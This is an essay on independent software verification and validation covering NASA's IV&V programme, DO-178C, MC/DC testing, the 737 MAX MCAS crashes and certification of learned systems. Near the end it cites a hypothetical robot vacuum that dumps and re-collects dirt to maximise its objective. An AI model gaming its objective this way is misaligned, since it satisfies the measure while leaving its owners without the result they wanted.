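The committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software for the National Academies in 1993 called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and split it into three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also have their own tools, but where building a second compiler or simulator would be impractical, they should test the shared one separately in case it hides errors from both teams. Managerial independence means the checkers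 belong to an outside organisation, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and report to the developers and the system's managers at the same time. Financial independence means the developers' managers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot divert it when the project runs short.

Few projects have all three in full. The committee described four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks | What the customer gains | What the customer loses |
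|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | Technical, managerial and financial independence | Speed, unless the two teams work closely together |
| Modified | A separate company, directed and paid by the same office as the developers | A fresh view, with some protection from the contract | Full managerial and financial independence |
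| Internal | Another department of the developer's company | Staff who already know the system, at lower cost | Distance from the company's habits, profits and peer pressure |
| Embedded | Members of the developer's staff under the same managers | The fastest feedback | Nearly all independence |

The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. At the opposite extreme, embedded checkers use the same checklists and attend the same meetings as the developers, and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing the fault.

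However, Air Force representatives told the committee that the farther a team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. By then, the developers may have already changed the design in question, or built so much on it that they no longer want to change it. The Air Force still thought IV&V was worth having, partly because developers take more care when they know a capable team will look at their work.

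For the Shuttle, NASA combined two of the arrangements. IBM and the other developers had internal teams, and two outside companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, provided modified IV&V. The outside companies reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on the ascent and descent software, and looked at other parts only when the programme had identified a pressing problem there. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it answered to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it was not financially independent because the programme provided some of its money for this work.

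### NASA's programme after Challenger

Although software did not cause the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, the inquiry changed how NASA checks software because it found that managers had accepted risks under schedule pressure while the safety panels lost influence. As Easterbrook recounts, two later National Research Council reports warned that NASA was repeating many of the same mistakes with software, and recommended independent verification and validation (IV&V) for the Shuttle and all future crewed missions. NASA's IV&V programme now has its main site in Fairmont, West Virginia.

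Under NASA's current rule, *SWE-141*, the analysts ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and keep working under adverse conditions such as a hardware fault. NASA also expects them to establish that "the 'right' system is being built", so they validate as well as verify. They should start no later than the review of the system's requirements.

A NASA project must have IV&V if it carries people, is expected to cost more than $1 billion over its life, or involves significant radioactive material. Most other projects above $250 million, and some cheaper high-priority ones, also need it if their payloads are in the two classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk. The previous version of the rule let the agency's chief of safety add other projects. That decision now belongs to the heads of mission directorates, who also have to deliver the missions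 their directorates run. The safety chief still oversees exceptions, according to NASA's guidance on tailoring the rule.

The rule requires all three kinds of independence and makes the Fairmont facility the sole provider unless NASA approves another. However, a project that qualifies but gets no central funding must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. Paying gives the project some influence over its checkers, which financial independence is meant to prevent.

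In July 2025, Beard's *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* reported that the White House had proposed cutting the IV&V programme from $43.3 million to $13.8 million for fiscal 2026, with most of the remaining money supporting missions to the Moon and Mars. Congress rejected the deep cut proposed for NASA overall, and in May 2026 House appropriators rejected a similar request for 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. These decisions protected NASA's total budget but not necessarily IV&V's share. NASA had still not released its 2026 spending plan by 20 April, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

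### Whether independence finds more errors

The budget dispute would be easier to judge if someone had counted the serious errors that independent analysts catch and developers would have missed. Air Force representatives told the Shuttle committee that their IV&V teams had found such errors, but the committee's account does not include a count.

Easterbrook describes a small number of studies from the decade before 1996, including one by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1985. Researchers recorded the number and severity of the problems that IV&V teams reported, and estimated what each would have cost if found later. By these estimates, IV&V paid for itself several times over. Easterbrook, who worked at the Fairmont facility and had no reason to play down the benefits, thought the studies "fraught with methodological difficulties". The savings depend on two doubtful assumptions: that problems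 cost more to repair the later they are found, and that nobody else would have found them soon afterwards.

He also compared the cost of IV&V for the Shuttle's software, about $3.2 million a year, with the cost of a replacement shuttle, about $2 billion. At those prices, IV&V would cover its cost if it prevented the loss of one vehicle in roughly 600 years of operation. This is a good argument for buying IV&V even if there is only a slim chance that it works, but it isn't evidence that IV&V works.

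More recently, NASA reported that in fiscal 2022 the programme closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects, and that 21 of those risks were directly related to software assurance. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these risks the projects would have dealt with anyway. A fair test would give similar projects the same budget for checking, have outsiders do the checking in some and the developers' own staff do it in others, and count the serious errors that remained in operation. This would be very hard for NASA because its missions are so few and so different.

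One case from the Space Station shows how outside analysts can find problems in requirements. The developers had described in English how a controller should recover from faults on the station's main communications link. One sentence contained so many conditions joined by "and" and "or" that the analysts could not interpret it with confidence. They rewrote the conditions as a table, turned the table into a formal model, and used a program to look for combinations of faults that called for two different recovery actions. They found a significant number. The requirements worked only if the software tested the conditions in the order they were listed, but the developers had not written that down.

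This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for independence, because the developers could have drawn the same table. Independence probably helped because the analysts had only the text to go on, while the developers may have known the intended order too well to notice that the text left it out. Independence also made the work more expensive. The analysts feared being drawn into the development, so they did not let developers use their tables in place of the original requirements. This meant the analysts had to maintain a second version of a document that kept changing. When the two sides disagreed about a problem, the analysts could take it to higher managers, but each step could add months, and senior managers at NASA often had little or no experience of software.

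The analysts had planned to do validation next, checking whether the recovery actions suited the ways the link could really fail. Before they started, they learned that the developers were rewriting that part of the requirements, so they postponed the work until the new version was ready.

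## Airborne software: DO-178C, and software that learns from data

Civil aviation splits verification and validation between two groups of engineers who follow different documents, whereas NASA expects its independent analysts to do both. Systems engineers decide what the software is for and validate its requirements under ARP4754, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. The software team then works to DO-178C, guidance that the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011 and that deals almost entirely with verification.

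Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the work passes from one group to the other. Suppose engineers identify fire in the cargo hold as a hazard and add a system to detect and put out fires. They then ask what new hazards that system brings, and repeat the analysis for its parts. When they reach the software, they stop analysing for safety, write requirements, and ask only that the program meet them. In his slides for a talk, *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby writes that DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guidance, "is about correctness, not safety".

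The safety analysis also sets the software's level, which depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives, meaning results the team must show it has achieved, at each level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to a safe landing | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
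| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | No comparable limit | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each failure must occur less than once per 10⁹ hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

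DO-178C relies heavily on traceability, the recorded links between requirements, code and tests. A system requirement with no linked software requirement shows that something was left out, and code that isn't linked to any requirement may do something nobody asked for.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At Level D, developers show that the high-level software requirements comply with and trace back to the system requirements, and that they are accurate and consistent. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in the guidance of why this is enough, and no definition of "accurate". They also found that the whole argument relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements being right.

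### Requirements that start with the programmers

Some requirements first appear during software development. Suppose a team is writing a program to display altitude, and the system requirements do not cover a brief loss of the sensor's signal. The programmers decide that the display will keep the last value until the signal returns. This is a derived requirement, because it does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement.

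A safety engineer would see that this requirement could leave a pilot descending through cloud with a frozen altitude on the screen, but programmers may see only a way to stop the display flickering. Under DO-178C the team must therefore give its derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Otherwise the team could write, implement and thoroughly test the requirement without anyone who understood the hazard having looked at it.

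The arrangement works only if the programmers recognise that they have made a decision. If they think the frozen value is an obvious reading of "display the altitude", they will link it to that requirement and send nothing back.

### Four tests instead of eight

At Level A, testers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a logical expression that determines what the program does next, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts that make it up. Testers must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own.

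Take a simplified rule for the wing spoilers of the A320 that crashed at Warsaw. The spoilers rise if the pilots have armed them (A) and either both main landing gear legs carry weight (B) or the wheels on both sides are turning fast enough (C). In logical form, this is "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough, with T for true and F for false:

| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on both legs (B) | Wheels turning (C) | Do the spoilers rise? |
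|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | No |
| TFF | Yes | No | No | No |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFF and TFT only in C. The result changes within each pair. Three conditions can combine in eight ways, so exhaustive testing would take eight tests. With ten conditions, it would take 1,024, but MC/DC may need as few as 11.

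Rushby points out two less obvious benefits of the rule. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can achieve the required coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. They can also find code that no requirements-based test reaches, which perhaps should not be there.

None of this shows that the decision is the one people want. TFF describes the Warsaw landing, where the spoilers were armed, but the aircraft was on one landing-gear leg and its wheels were not turning fast enough on both sides. Under the rule, the spoilers should stay down, so a tester who saw them stay down would record a pass.

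### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engines add lift that pushes it higher still. The rules require the control column to get steadily heavier in the pilot's hands as the nose rises, and the extra lift prevents this. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to the flight control computer.

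Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, set out what MCAS had to do in its final report, published in October 2019. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, MCAS had to move the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

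On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty calibration. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. In both crashes, MCAS responded to a high reading as Boeing had specified, and investigators did not trace either crash to code that departed from its requirements.

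Boeing had wrongly assumed that the sensor's reading would be close enough to the truth and that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. It knew that sensors fail, but accepted the risk because of the second assumption. On that basis it classed the hazard as "major" rather than catastrophic, and a major hazard does not require a second sensor. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed the industry's guidelines but proved incorrect.

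The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in September 2019 why testing had not disproved the assumption about pilots. Boeing's test pilots had coped in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the simulator did not reproduce the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the crews had alerts about unreliable speed and altitude while the nose kept dropping. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

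The requirements had grown during development. Boeing first designed MCAS only for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international team of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. DO-178C's route for derived requirements could hardly have helped, because this change was made at a level above the software team. The systems engineers needed to validate MCAS again, using a simulator that reproduced the sensor failure and all the alerts it caused.

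The repair mainly changed the requirements. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

The same aircraft also had the opposite kind of fault, in which the software did not meet its requirement. Boeing required an alert on every 737 MAX when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Comparing the software with the requirement could have revealed the fault. Boeing noticed it in 2017 and put off the correction. KNKT listed the missing alert as a contributing factor, because with it the mechanics might have found the miscalibrated sensor before the last flight.

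### Whether the requirements are to blame

Years before the MAX crashed, Rushby argued that aviation's weak point was the step from system requirements to software requirements. By then, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, though there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. He concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

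A 2008 accident fits his account well. A faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent brief false spikes in the angle-of-attack data, and the flight control computers twice pitched the aircraft down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the algorithm for filtering out such spikes could not handle two of them about 1.2 seconds apart, a pattern the designers had not foreseen.

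MCAS is an even clearer example, but several things weaken the general claim. Rushby had to rely on incident reports and anecdotes because companies do not publish their records of errors. Flight testing also removes coding errors more readily than mistaken requirements, because a coding error tends to make the program do something its testers did not expect, while a program that follows a mistaken requirement does what they expect. Most of the errors left in service would therefore be in requirements even if DO-178B had only a modest effect on the code. The missing alert on the MAX also shows that software can enter service without meeting its requirements.

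Rushby was unsure how much credit the guidance deserved. Aircraft makers have long experience, change their designs slowly and investigate every accident, all of which would improve safety under almost any standard. He was also puzzled about why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures, since tolerable failures are expressed as rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, while the objectives are all about correctness.

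His answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, uses the idea of perfect software. Correct software meets its written requirements, while perfect software meets the requirements it should have had, and so never fails dangerously. A fuel program is correct if it pumps fuel between tanks as specified. It is perfect only if the aircraft also stays balanced and the engines never run dry. The chance of failure then has an upper limit:

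P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Rushby supposed that recent software failed about once in 10⁷ hours, and that flight testing had kept the second factor on the right below 10⁻³. Level A work would then leave a chance of about one in 10,000 that the software is imperfect. The numbers are guesses, and he admitted that he took shortcuts in the mathematics. But the formula shows why the requirements matter so much. More thorough verification reduces only the part of P(imperfect) that comes from departures from the requirements.

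*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats DO-178C as a model on the grounds that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under it. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that claim is true only if "failure" means a departure from the requirements. By Rushby's standard of perfection, MCAS failed in both crashes.

### When nobody can write the specification

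Engineers face a different difficulty with software that learns from data. Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway and helps a pilot line up with it. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a runway looks like in every light and weather. So the engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it labels most of them correctly. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from aerospace, rail and car engineers, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) wrote that the basic difference from a conventional program is that data, rather than instructions, determine what the component does.

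The usual checks are then much less useful. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) found that the code reviews and coverage tests that carmakers use do not carry over to neural networks. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a tester can run all of it with a few pictures and learn almost nothing about which runways the network will fail to detect.

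Engineers can still write three partial substitutes for a specification. For the runway system, a data requirement might call for pictures from every season, at many airports, with labels that two people have checked. A performance target might be to find the runway in 99.9 per cent of pictures not used in training. Limits on operating conditions might restrict the system to daylight, paved runways and at least five kilometres of visibility. Engineers can verify all three, but none specifies what the network should do with a given new picture.

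Validation becomes harder too, because the engineers have assumed that the pictures in the data resemble what the camera will see in service, much as Boeing assumed that its simulation resembled a real sensor failure. If most of the winter pictures come from airports that clear their snow promptly, the network may meet its target and still fail at an airport that does not.

A performance target is also much weaker than it looks when compared with the failure rates for Level A. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of research on certifying software that learns from data, which concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during flight and restrictions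 on the design each meet only some of the objectives. Rushby had already suggested monitoring for conventional software. A much simpler program checks for violations of the system's safety requirements and raises an alarm, so that other systems ignore the faulty one. Monitoring is even more attractive for a neural network, because engineers can specify the monitor completely.

### Where the aviation rules stand in 2026

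In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully with the old method of passing requirements down from the system to its parts. It said regulators should instead ask how the developers chose and labelled the data, where the system may operate, and how it performs on cases outside its training.

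EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V-model's order of work into a W. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, describes the version in the draft industry standard. In that version, the first V covers design and validation. Engineers set the requirements, gather the data, and train and check the network. In the second V, they put the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. They do have an exact specification for this second step, because the installed network should give the same answers as the trained one. A correct installation will therefore repeat the trained network's mistakes, such as identifying a motorway as a runway.

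None of this is yet law or a finished standard. EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present.

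The industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, has been delayed repeatedly. Around mid-2025, EUROCAE listed the end of that year as its target. In August, the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. The page listed supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning as due by mid-2027.

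### Boehm's questions in AI research

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark applied the two questions more broadly, to divide up the technical work of making AI safe. They used "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validity. They added security against tampering, and control, which they summed up as whether people can fix a system they have built wrong.

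Their example of a validity problem was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. An engineer could prove that it maximises the dirt it collects, and the owner would still have a dirty floor. Boehm's order-processing team had made the same kind of mistake by hand. The robot's designers are less likely to notice it in advance, because the robot finds its own way of following the instruction.

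Companies that build products with machine learning tend to validate by experiment. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, interviewed 11 developers and scientists at nine companies. Most said that validating a system meant checking whether it improved the company's key measures, typically by giving some users the new version and others the old. This kind of experiment is closer to Boehm's validation than testing against a document is, provided the measure reflects what users need. For example, the library could raise the share of reminders that people open without getting its books back.

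One team ran into trouble at launch because nobody had written a system requirement. The team had planned to run its model when a user saved a sentence, but the model worked so well that they ran it after every word instead. The flood of requests on launch day forced several engineers to drop their work and investigate. Wu drew eight recommendations from the interviews, including that teams should treat data as a separate component with its own requirements and checks. He concluded that the V-model suited many of the difficulties people described, although it takes extra effort and is poorly suited to frequent changes. Wu gathered opinions from people within two steps of his own contacts, and did not compare projects with and without the V-model.

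A more recent but very small experiment did make a comparison. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) applied the V-model to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another until it decides it has finished. Separate checkers reviewed the agent's individual steps and its final answer, and the agent could not overrule them. Agents without the checkers answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit. An agent with the checkers but no separate planning stage answered eight of the ten and declined to answer the other two. Simple programmed rules, which cost nothing to run, made eight of the nine corrections.

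The results come from only 47 runs on five distinct problems, with a model far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The checked agents also had extra controls on repeated actions and unreadable output, so the checkers may not account for all of the improvement. And as Afoud and Wu note, a programmed rule passes any wrong answer whose error it does not test for. One question asked for the son of the navigator John Cabot. A rule that the answer must appear somewhere in the retrieved text would accept the correct answer, Sebastian Cabot, but it would also accept John Cabot.
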